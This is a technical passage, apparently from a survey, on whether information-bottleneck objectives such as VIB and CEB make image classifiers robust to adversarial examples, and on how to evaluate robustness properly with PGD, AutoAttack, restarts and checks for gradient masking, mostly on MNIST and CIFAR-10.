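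Korshunova and colleagues cite a similar diagnosis by Cemgil and others for the β-VAE, a generative model related to VIB. The β-VAE objective doesn't constrain how the encoder behaves on inputs away from the data, so increasing β is not enough to reduce sensitivity unless something else makes the encoder smooth.

### Information ignores distance

Mutual information also stays the same under any invertible recoding of Z. If a noiseless encoder gives each of the 60,000 MNIST training images its own code, I(X;Z) on that set is log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits, whether the codes are far apart or very close together. The value changes only when codes merge or separate, so its gradient with respect to the encoder's parameters is zero almost everywhere, as Amjad and Geiger point out.

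Dividing every pixel value by 100 also leaves both mutual informations unchanged, but it makes an attack budget of 0.1 a hundred times larger relative to the images. The budget limits the distance between the original and perturbed inputs, so mutual information alone cannot determine how large a perturbation a classifier can withstand.

Two encoders can keep the same amount of information but differ in how easily an attacker can change their codes. Suppose an input has two numbers, x₁, which is +10 or −10, and x₂, which is +0.1 or −0.1. Both always have the same sign as the label, and the two labels are equally common. One encoder keeps only the sign of x₁, and the other keeps only the sign of x₂. Each code has one bit of information about the label and one bit about the input, so both score 1 − β on the bottleneck objective. Both also have zero residual information, so CEB's ideal objective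 scores them equally too. However, an attacker must change x₁ by more than 10 to flip the first code, but needs to change x₂ by only slightly more than 0.1 to flip the second.

The Gaussian encoders of VIB have the same problem. Suppose one encoder has mean 0.2·x₁ and another has mean 20·x₂, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. On the data, both means are always +2 or −2.

| | Mean 0.2·x₁ | Mean 20·x₂ |
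|---|---|---|
| VIB penalty | 2.32 nats | 2.32 nats |
| CEB penalty, with matching class priors | 0 | 0 |
| Average squared length of the code | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Slope of the mean | 0.2 | 20 |
| Movement of the mean under a change of 0.1 | 0.02 | 2 |

With a perturbation budget of 0.1, an attacker can move the code that depends on x₁ from 2 to at most 2.02, which is the harmless case from the start of this section. The attacker can move the code that depends on x₂ from 2 to 0, where the decoder can only guess. Limiting the size of a code restricts where the data's codes lie, but not how steeply the encoder changes between them.

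Ordinary training might still favour x₁, for a reason unrelated to compression. In a linear classifier that starts with zero weights, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the size of its input, so the weight on x₁ grows a hundred times faster than the other. Rescaling both inputs to the same range before training is common and removes this advantage, but it doesn't change the attacker's budget in the original units.

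Adding noise to the code solves part of the problem. Noise makes nearby codes of different classes hard to distinguish, so the label term of the loss favors encoders that separate them. Amjad and Geiger credit the success of trained bottleneck models to such departures from the original objective, and Kirsch and colleagues consider it unclear whether the bottleneck principle itself brings the benefits. But inputs with well-separated codes can still be close together, as they are for the encoder that uses x₂.

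"Compression" can also refer to a network's weights, and this kind can make a classifier more sensitive. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) studied networks that are easy to prune because a few neurons or directions dominate each layer. A layer stretches its input by different factors in different directions. If 100 factors all equal 1, their squares add up to 100. If one direction has the same total to itself, its factor is 10, so the layer makes a perturbation in that direction ten times larger. Barsbey and colleagues derived a sensitivity bound that reflects this concentration. They found that the networks were vulnerable to both L∞ and L2 attacks, and that adversarial training did not remove the vulnerability.

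### Two toy problems

Korshunova and colleagues tested whether a trained VIB model would pick out the robust feature in a problem much like the two-number example. The first input, x₁, is uniform between 0 and 10 for one label and between −10 and 0 for the other, so its sign always reveals the label. The second, x₂, lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The ideal code is the sign of x₁, since x₂ adds no information about the label once that sign is known.

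Korshunova and colleagues trained a VIB model with a two-dimensional code for 1,000 steps on fresh batches of 1,024 points. The model still used x₂ as well, which left it open to an attack that adds 1 to x₂ or subtracts 1, depending on the label. They imitated such attacks by testing the model on points from the regions where x₂ has the wrong sign.

They suggest several possible causes: stochastic gradient descent, the approximations in the VIB loss, the competition between its two terms, or something not yet understood. A simple encoder could also contribute, because an encoder that only computes weighted sums cannot output the sign of x₁. About a tenth of the points have x₁ between −1 and 1, so their codes fall near the decision boundary, where noise easily obscures the label. Adding some weight on x₂ helps with those points.

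Their other problem comes from earlier work by Tsipras and others. The input x₁ equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.95. Another 100 inputs are each weakly informative, with a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. An attack with an L∞ budget of 0.6 cannot flip x₁, but it can shift every weak input to the distribution of the opposite class. Korshunova and colleagues found that the VIB model was more robust than a linear classifier when it made predictions from sampled codes, but not when it decoded the mean. They note that one might expect compression to make the model focus on x₁.

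The bottleneck objective gives no reason to expect the code to focus on x₁ here. The average of the 100 weak inputs has a mean of ±0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. A one-bit code based on that sign has about 0.985 bits of information about the label, while a one-bit code based on x₁ has about 0.71. Both have one bit of information about the input, so the fragile code, which uses the weak inputs, scores higher at every β. Korshunova and colleagues acknowledge that after a shift of 0.6, the original label may no longer be the right one under the data distribution, which is a weakness of the example.

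### Penalising sensitivity directly

If the aim is a code that changes little when the input does, the loss can include that change explicitly. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, use the Fisher information of the code with respect to the input:

Φ(Z|X) = E[ ‖∇ₓ log p(z|x)‖² ]

Φ measures how quickly the distribution of codes changes as the input changes. For a Gaussian encoder with a constant standard deviation σ, it is the average sum of the squared slopes of the means, divided by σ². In the two-number example, it equals (0.2/0.5)² = 0.16 for the encoder that uses x₁ and (20/0.5)² = 1,600 for the one that uses x₂. For a linear encoder with fixed noise, penalizing Φ amounts to the familiar penalty on squared weights. Doubling both the code and its noise leaves Φ unchanged, but rescaling the input changes it, as a measure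 of robustness requires.

The new objective adds this penalty to the bottleneck:

minimise −I(Z;Y) + γ · I(X;Z) + β · Φ(Z|X)

Here β sets the strength of the Fisher penalty and γ sets the strength of compression. Pensia and colleagues show that γ can be zero, because for inputs with a suitably smooth density, any limit on Φ also limits I(X;Z). Low sensitivity therefore implies compression, but the two-number example shows that the converse is false.

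They also derive a robustness guarantee. When an input moves by an L2 distance ε, the KL divergence between its old and new code distributions is at most about ½ε²Φ at that input. A small divergence means that the label probabilities, averaged over the noise, change little. If the predicted label leads the runner-up by a wide enough margin, it stays in front. For any η, the share of inputs whose label no such change can flip is therefore at least

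P(margin > √η) − ε²Φ(Z|X)/η

apart from terms that are negligible for small ε. If 95% of images have a margin above 0.5, Φ is 5 and ε is 0.1, the bound is 0.95 − 0.05/0.25 = 75%. An L∞ budget of 0.1 on MNIST is far harder to cover, because it allows an L2 distance of up to 2.8. With the same Φ, the subtracted term would be over 150, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

The Fisher penalty can also lower clean accuracy. In an example from Pensia and colleagues, two Gaussian classes have centres at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a variance of 2 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second. The most accurate linear classifier relies mainly on the second coordinate and is 99% accurate on clean data. A classifier that weights both coordinates equally is only 91% accurate on clean data, but under attacks with an L2 budget of 1 its accuracy is 65%, compared with 58% for the first classifier. As the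 Fisher penalty grows, the solution shifts towards equal weights, and if the penalty grows further, noise obscures the signal.

On MNIST, Pensia and colleagues attacked their models with FGSM at ε = 0.1, using ten random starts and averaging predictions over 12 sampled codes. Without the penalty, accuracy under this attack was 14.31% for a one-layer network and 2.6% for a deeper one. The penalty raised both figures, but too large a penalty lowered the deeper network's accuracy again, and clean accuracy fell throughout. Accuracy under PGD was lower but followed the same trend, and stronger attacks defeated the classifier. A small Φ guarantees only that the code changes slowly on average at the data points themselves. The code can still change quickly a short distance away, or at a few unusual images.

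### Worst-case information

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, bring the attacker into the definition. Their representation vulnerability is the largest drop in mutual information that an attacker can cause by moving every input within the budget:

RV = I(X;Z) − min I(X′;Z′)

X′ is the distribution of the moved inputs, and Z′ is the distribution of their codes. In the two-number example, an attacker with a budget just over 0.1 can make x₂ positive for every input. The code based on x₂ then becomes constant and loses all its information, so its vulnerability is 1 bit. The code based on x₁ has a vulnerability of zero.

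For equally common classes, Zhu and colleagues proved that every classifier built on the code has an adversarial risk (one minus its true robust accuracy) of at least

1 − ( I(X;Z) − RV + log 2 ) / log(number of classes)

I(X;Z) − RV is the information that remains under the worst attack. With ten classes and no information remaining, robust accuracy cannot exceed 30%. With 1.08 nats, the highest value among the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the limit is 77%. Under PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was close to zero for standard networks and around 50% for adversarially trained ones. Keeping enough information under attack is thus necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and compressing the representation too far can make robustness impossible.

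Discarding too much information can also harm in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its input. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) used a related inequality and found that error rose steadily with compression, until the model was nearly guessing at random. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) also includes the attack in its measure. It studies models that control robots and defines robustness as the mutual information between the actions chosen with and without an attack. It proves an upper limit on capability and robustness together.

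Zhu and colleagues' theorem is more certain than the numbers in their bound. They estimate mutual information with a separate neural network and use PGD to look for the inputs that lower the estimate most. The true value is usually infinite for a noiseless network with continuous inputs, so Amjad and Geiger warn that a finite estimate reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the network.

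Zhu and colleagues also trained encoders, without labels, to maximise the information their codes keep under attack. They trained a small classifier on these codes and attacked the whole system with PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 14.1%, compared with 0.2% for an encoder trained to maximise ordinary mutual information. Adversarially training the small classifier raised this to 31.5%, still below the 40.5% of a network trained adversarially with labels throughout. The encoder's training already used attacked images, because each step searched for the perturbations that destroy the most information.

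## Running attacks of increasing strength

An attack becomes stronger if it has a larger perturbation budget or searches the same region better. A larger budget can lower true robust accuracy but cannot raise it, because the region for a budget of 16/255 contains the whole region for 8/255. A better search leaves true robust accuracy unchanged and brings the measured accuracy closer to it.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) varied both the attack's search and its budget on CIFAR-10. One network, adversarially trained with PGD at 8/255, had an accuracy of 35% under FGSM, 29.5% under 25-step PGD and 27.5% under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks. All three attacks had a budget of 8/255, so the differences come from the search. Doubling the budget lowered accuracy under PGD from 29.5% to 8%. Another network, trained on FGSM examples at 16/255, had an accuracy of 77%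 under FGSM at 8/255 but 0% under PGD with the same budget, so its true robust accuracy at 8/255 was 0%.

Before the first attack, the tester has to settle the norm, the pixel scale, the budget and how the classifier makes predictions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that the attacker know how the defence works and attack the whole defence end to end. It advises against relying only on standard attacks with default settings, because their designers tuned them on earlier defences.

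### Steps and step size

Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel by at most 0.4 in total. That is enough to cross the 0.4-wide region allowed by a budget of 0.2, but not the 0.6-wide region allowed by their budget of 0.3. On MNIST this shortfall affects only the grey pixels. A blank pixel cannot go below 0, so at a budget of 0.3 its region is only 0.3 wide.

Those 40 steps are just enough only if the gradient keeps the same sign throughout. A safer attack can cross the region several times. For example, 100 steps of ε/4 can travel 25ε, more than twelve times the region's width of 2ε.

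A fixed step size can distort a robustness curve. With 40 steps of 0.01, the attack can cross the full allowed region twice at a budget of 0.1, but only two fifths of it at 0.5. The search therefore gets worse as the budget grows, and the curve may overstate robustness at large budgets. Making the step size a fixed fraction of the budget avoids this.

Running an attack for more steps does not guarantee a stronger attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven fixed step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the highest value they could reach. Large steps explore the region but overshoot the peaks, while small steps climb only the nearest peak.

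Auto-PGD, an alternative to ordinary PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and adjusts it during the attack. In a 100-step run, it first checks whether to halve the step size after 22 steps, then at shrinking intervals. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then. After each halving, it returns to the best point so far. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD variants on 32 of 43 models.

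Carlini and colleagues recommend testing whether an attack has enough steps by doubling the number and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. For perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks with a step size of 1/255 to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though they cite one case that needed a million.

### Restarts

Suppose each restart independently breaks a particular input with probability 0.1. Ten restarts break it with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%, and forty with probability 1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 98.5%. If the probability per restart is only 0.01, forty restarts break it with probability 33%, and reaching 98.5% takes about 420 restarts.

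A single run cannot show how these probabilities vary between inputs. If it breaks 10% of the images, every image may have had a probability of 0.1, or a tenth of the images may always break while the others never do. After forty restarts, robust accuracy would be 1.5% in the first case and 90% in the second. The number of restarts therefore matters a lot for some models. Korshunova and colleagues, for example, reduced a VIB model's accuracy on MNIST to zero at a budget of 0.2 by adding restarts alone.

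The arithmetic is based on independent restarts, but different runs can follow similar paths because random changes to the pixels may barely alter the network's output. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) describes a remedy by Tashiro and others that uses the first few steps to push the output in a random direction. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points work well.

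Evaluators should also combine the results of different attacks image by image. If one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 60, accuracy is 60% under the first and 70% under the second. Together they break 60 images, so robust accuracy is at most 40%.

### What the attack maximises

PGD usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. Let sᵢ be the network's score for class i before the softmax function, and pᵢ the resulting probability. For true label y, the gradient is

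∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)·∇ₓs_y + Σ pᵢ·∇ₓsᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient approaches 0. If the true class's logit exceeds a single rival's by 10, 1 − p_y is about 0.00005. Small coefficients alone don't weaken an L∞ attack, which uses only the sign of the gradient, but rounding them to 0 can. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a lead of 20 rounds p_y to exactly 1, which removes the first term. At a lead of a little over 100, the rival's probability also rounds to 0, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

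A network can give its top class such a lead in score without becoming more robust. Multiplying all its scores by 100 turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 100 but leaves every predicted label the same. VIB and CEB don't rule this out, because they penalise the code and not the decoder's weights. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel. At a budget of 0.031, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 40.2%. Dividing the scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

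The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced, avoids the softmax function:

M = (highest wrong score) − s_y

The margin loss is positive exactly when the network makes a mistake, and its gradient does not shrink as confidence grows. It still depends on the scale of the scores, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 12, 4 and 2, with the true class first, the margin loss is −8 and the DLR loss is −8/10 = −0.8. Multiplying the scores by 100 changes the margin loss to −800 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.8. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so it cannot be used to test a two-class model.

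None of these losses always gives the strongest attack. Antoniou and colleagues attacked 25 adversarially trained networks with 100 steps of PGD. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 66.7% under attack with cross-entropy and 60.4% with the margin loss. On another, cross-entropy was stronger, leaving an accuracy of 46.3% compared with 47.4% for the margin loss.

They also built a three-class example in which the margin loss gets stuck. The margin loss targets the wrong class with the highest score, but that class is out of reach. Another wrong class has a slightly lower score but a closer boundary, which cross-entropy finds because it depends on all the scores. (With the printed weights, the closer boundary is 0.5 away, outside the stated L2 budget of 0.4, but the effect appears at a budget of 0.55.) Starting each run with cross-entropy and then switching to the margin or DLR loss beat the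 corresponding single-loss attacks on all 25 networks.

Targeted attacks deal with the same problem by pursuing each wrong class separately. The attacker runs PGD once per target, which takes nine runs with ten classes, and counts the image as broken if any run produces a wrong label. Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of their DLR attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 cases, in one case reducing robust accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%. On MNIST the untargeted version was usually slightly stronger. Athalye and colleagues tested only one random target per image on ImageNet, which is much easier for the classifier, so their results are not comparable with those from attacks on every wrong class.

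### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, also by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

| Attack | Information it uses | What it looks for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | Any wrong label within the budget | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Gradients | Each of nine wrong labels within the budget | 9 × 100 steps |
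| FAB, targeted | Gradients | The smallest change that gives a wrong label | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Scores only | Any wrong label within the budget, by random search | 5,000 queries |

Using different attacks helps because each one fails badly on some models. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% under the targeted DLR attack. On another network, with a clean accuracy of 79.3%, FAB found no adversarial examples, but Square Attack lowered accuracy to 20.4% and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.5%.

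Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, since its settings are fixed and cannot be adapted to the weaknesses of a particular defence.

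### Attacks without the model's gradients

Square Attack needs no gradients, so it can succeed when gradients are useless. SPSA estimates the gradient instead of computing it directly, by comparing the network's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. These methods need many more queries than PGD, sometimes over 100,000 per image according to Carlini and colleagues. They also warn that these methods tend to fail on models with random noise.

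In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network similar to the target, finds adversarial examples for it with PGD, and tries them on the target. Carlini and colleagues advise making the substitute as similar to the target as possible. For a VIB classifier, the natural choice is the same architecture trained on the same images with β = 0. Carlini and colleagues also suggest attacking an adversarially trained network, whose adversarial examples often transfer well.

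### Noisy encoders

With a noisy encoder, each gradient contains a random error, which an attacker can reduce by averaging the gradient over several draws of the noise. Athalye and colleagues call this expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. A single draw has the correct sign 58% of the time, the average of 20 draws 81%, and the average of 100 draws 98%. Over 40 steps of 0.01, the pixel moves an average of 0.06 in the right direction with one draw per step, 0.25 with 20, and 0.38 with 100, assuming it doesn't reach the edge of the allowed region.

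The attack should target the same prediction that the tester scores. If the classifier decodes the mean code, the attacker can switch the noise off and needs no averaging. If the classifier averages probabilities over 12 draws, the attacker should compute the loss from the average probability rather than average the 12 losses, which gives a different gradient. For example, if two draws give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, averaging their losses gives the second draw nine times the weight of the first in the gradient, although the attack has already fooled the second. Korshunova and colleagues found that VIB models can have different robust accuracies in the two prediction modes, so a result for one does not carry over to the other.

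A classifier's own randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose a noisy classifier mislabels an unaltered image on 2% of passes. If the tester checks the prediction once after each of 40 restarts and counts any mistake as a success, the attack will appear to succeed 55% of the time even if it does nothing. The tester should instead choose one attacked image and score it with fresh noise. Croce and Hein average accuracy over five such runs.

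For noisy models, they also average 20 gradients per step in Auto-PGD and 20 outputs per query in Square Attack. They leave out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can push the example back across. This version of AutoAttack gave lower accuracies than reported for all nine noisy defences they tested, by more than 10 percentage points for seven. To check the attack itself, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the noise to a single draw. If the attack still fails, the noise is probably not the reason.

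### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a model's gradients do not lead to them. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defence's design causes the masking, and they distinguish three kinds.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of numerical problems or a step such as rounding, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can run the real step forwards but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
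- Stochastic gradients vary with random noise, and the remedy is averaging.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. If each of 50 stages halves the gradient, for instance, the result is about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size. The attacker can search over a different variable that bypasses the long computation.

Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at a machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

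Training can also produce masking unintentionally. Gomes plotted the loss of FGSM-trained networks along the gradient direction. The loss rose sharply close to the image and then quickly fell, so a full-size FGSM step landed beyond the peak.

### Checks for masking

Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues list behaviours that should not occur if an attack is working properly. The main checks are these:

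| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| Many steps succeed more often than one | PGD can reach every point that FGSM can, so a worse result means that it got stuck |
| White-box attacks beat transfer and gradient-free attacks | An attacker who knows the weights can also use every method that ignores them |
| Random sampling finds nothing that PGD missed | PGD should be better at finding high loss than 100,000 random guesses |
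| Accuracy falls as the budget grows | Each larger region contains the smaller ones |
| Accuracy reaches chance at a large enough budget, and zero with no limit | The attacker can erase the image or replace it with one from another class |
| Results settle as steps and restarts grow | If accuracy is still falling, the search is incomplete |

The threshold for the chance-level check is an L∞ budget of 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which lets an attacker turn every image uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy at that budget cannot exceed 10%. On the scale of −1 to 1 that Alemi and colleagues used, the threshold is 1. For black-and-white MNIST digits, the same change has an L2 norm of 0.5 × √784 = 14. Carlini and colleagues note that the median digit is an L2 distance of less than 9 from a digit with a different label, so an L2 robustness claim can fail well below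 14.

Korshunova and colleagues found that some VIB models had accuracy above 10% under FGSM at a budget of 0.5. This shows that FGSM missed adversarial examples, but it doesn't show whether a stronger gradient attack would find them.

Some of the checks can also raise false alarms. Gomes treats a large gap between one-step and many-step attacks as a sign of masking, but an ordinary ResNet-18 in the same experiments had 43% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. Croce and Hein attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy was 88.6% under Square Attack and 90.6% under both versions of Auto-PGD. The gradient attacks missed some adversarial examples, but the network was still very robust, so the size of a discrepancy matters more than whether there is one.

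### Why passing is not proof

The Feature Scatter defence passed most of Gomes's checks. At 8/255, its accuracy was 71.5% under FGSM and 67.5% under PGD, and the gradient-free SPSA attack beat PGD by at most half a point. Accuracy under PGD fell with a larger perturbation budget and reached zero with an unlimited one. But AutoAttack at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 39%. Gomes's accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 images, but the 28-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack is far too large to be sampling error.

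*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample using parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns the noise's strength during training. The method's inventors had reported that it passed all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without this noise, then attacked both versions at 4/255 with ten PGD steps and five restarts. The plain network had an accuracy of 50.9%. One noisy version appeared almost ten points more robust under ordinary PGD, at 60.6%, but its accuracy was only 44.5%, about six points below the plain network's, when each step averaged 25 gradients.

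Popovic and colleagues relied on the passing result reported in the inventors' paper and did not rerun the five checks on their own networks. The experiment still shows why the checks can miss noise. All five compare attacks, and if every attack follows a noisy gradient, the ranking of the attacks can look normal. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding gradient averaging to the checks, but do not claim that this would catch every case.

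### Masking caused by private training

In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) found gradient masking in networks that were not trained to resist attacks. The networks were trained with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. Each update clips the examples' gradients to a maximum length C and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C and a setting σ. The noise is present only in training, so the finished network is deterministic. Earlier work by Tursynbek and others had suggested that some settings also made networks more robust.

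Boenisch and colleagues trained two small architectures on MNIST and attacked 1,000 correctly classified images. For one architecture with privacy settings of C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.3 stopped improving after about ten steps, well short of breaking every image. Yet these two networks were among the easiest to fool with the Boundary Attack. At an L2 budget of 1, it broke 98.3% and 93.6% of their images, against 19.1% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The other architecture showed no plateau under PGD, so the masking depended on the network as well as the privacy settings.

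They then chose settings that made the masking worse. In three such networks, most of the gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large. PGD no longer improved with more steps or larger budgets, and adversarial examples transferred readily from one network to another. An unbounded attack still succeeded on every image, so all three networks passed that check. For one network, some of the resulting images were entirely black, which an unbounded attack can always produce.

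### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations still build on AutoAttack, which also underlies the public leaderboard RobustBench. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes an open-source tool that screens a model for masking before running any slow attacks. One screening measure is how well the network's internal features separate the classes, which takes about a thirtieth of the time of the attacks. Another tests whether PGD has reached a point where no small allowed step would raise the loss. The tool then attacks the model under several norms and reports both the average and the worst result, which differed by 23.5 percentage points on leading CIFAR-10 models. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations flagged by the screening did have masking, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screening missed.

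Talluri's review also describes two failures that AutoAttack alone might not explain. Li and others (2025) found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain training settings. Kassis and others (2025) studied defences that use a diffusion model to remove perturbations before classification. These defences failed once the attack computed the correct gradients and sampled the randomness properly.

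Attacks tailored to a defence take expert time, and researchers have begun to automate the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write these attacks. An agent receives the paper and code for a defence and must produce adversarial images that defeat it. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. To find the real ones, the team searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code, but they could get the code running for only 46 papers.

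In the first version, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. In the conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. These results used models from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what newer ones can do. A failed automated attack, like a failed manual one, does not show that the defence is robust. A successful attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered images and measure the perturbations.

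## Compression-trained classifiers on MNIST

MNIST was the first test for many compression objectives and is still a common one. The networks are small, so testers can train them repeatedly and run attacks with many restarts. One kind of robustness is also unusually easy to achieve on MNIST because of a property of its images.

### What MNIST can test

Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 (blank) or 1 (ink), and L∞ attacks on MNIST are usually allowed to change each pixel by at most 0.3. An attacker can therefore raise a blank pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a full-ink pixel to at least 0.7. If a classifier first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, it undoes the attack everywhere except on grey pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, which are mostly at the edges of strokes. Rounding would be much less useful on photographs, whose pixels take values across the whole range.

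Adversarially trained networks learn something similar. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) examined the 32 first-layer filters of a small MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks. Some, together with the activation function that follows, acted as thresholds. Networks trained against L2 or L1 attacks had no such filters (the L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixels), probably because these budgets let an attacker concentrate on a few pixels. With an L2 budget of 2, for example, an attacker can push 15 blank pixels just past 0.5, and rounding would turn each into full ink.

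Thresholds also flatten the gradient, because a small change to a pixel well below the threshold has no effect on the output. Mądry and colleagues suggested that this caused the gradient masking in their MNIST networks. The 2019 paper found no consistent relation between the number of threshold filters and whether masking occurred.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported more than 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks at a perturbation budget of 0.3, and more than 95% under transfer attacks. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued that the dataset was still far from solved, because every neural network could be fooled by changes that were small or made no sense to a person. Croce and Hein later lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.6% with Square Attack alone.

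More recent figures are similar or somewhat higher. *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference* (Qian, Chen and Huang, 2021) reports 88.3% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.3 with PGD training alone, and 93.6% with additional training objectives. Both results were measured against 40-step PGD with a random start, a weaker test than AutoAttack. Accuracies of about 88% to 94% are the standard of comparison for a compression objective that never trains on attacked images.

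MNIST results are therefore better evidence that a defence is weak than that it is strong. A classifier that fails at a perturbation budget of 0.1 on such simple images is unlikely to do well on photographs, but one that succeeds at 0.3 may only have learned to round pixel values to black or white.

### The original VIB experiment

Alemi and colleagues compared VIB networks at many values of β with an ordinary deterministic network and one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They attacked the first 1,000 test images. For each β they trained three networks and ran each attack three times. Every network classified more than 98.4% of the clean test set correctly, so differences in clean accuracy cannot explain the results.

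Averaging the predictions over 12 draws of the code gave the attacker a more consistent gradient and made an attack less likely to succeed only because of an unusual draw.

Under FGSM, one of the two attacks, the ordinary network's accuracy was about 5% and the dropout network's about 16% at a budget of 0.35. At 0.5, the figures were about 1% and 5%. The VIB networks did better than both, and their advantage grew with β. Alemi and colleagues concluded that VIB networks seemed to be learning to ignore more of the perturbation.

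The size of this advantage is hard to judge because the plots show VIB's accuracy divided by the other network's. A classifier that guesses at random among ten digits would have a tenfold advantage over an ordinary network that scores 1%. The budgets of 0.35 and 0.5 may also be on the networks' own pixel scale of −1 to 1, which would make them only 0.175 and 0.25 on the usual scale of 0 to 1.

The other attack was Carlini and Wagner's L2 optimisation attack, which sets no fixed limit on the size of the change to the image. It tries to minimise both the L2 size of the change and a penalty, weighted by a constant C, for failing to produce a wrong label. The search stops at a maximum number of iterations and a maximum value of C. Alemi and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's code and settings, and ran the attack both untargeted and with a random wrong label as the target.

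The ordinary and dropout networks both had 0% accuracy under this attack, whether or not it was targeted. The VIB networks had much higher accuracy over a fairly wide range of β. In a smaller demonstration, Alemi and colleagues used the attack to try to turn the first ten zeros in the test set into ones, a pair they chose because people find these digits the least alike. With a reasonably large β, the attack often failed. When it succeeded, it changed fewer pixels than it did for the ordinary network, but by larger amounts.

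Adversarial examples always exist when the size of the change is unlimited, as it is here, because changing enough pixels can turn a 0 into a 1. Accuracy above zero therefore means that the attack failed to find some of them, whereas under an attack with a budget there may be none to find. The changes that the attack did find are only upper limits on the smallest changes that would have worked. Both results could mean that VIB moved the decision boundary further away or that it made the boundary harder to find.

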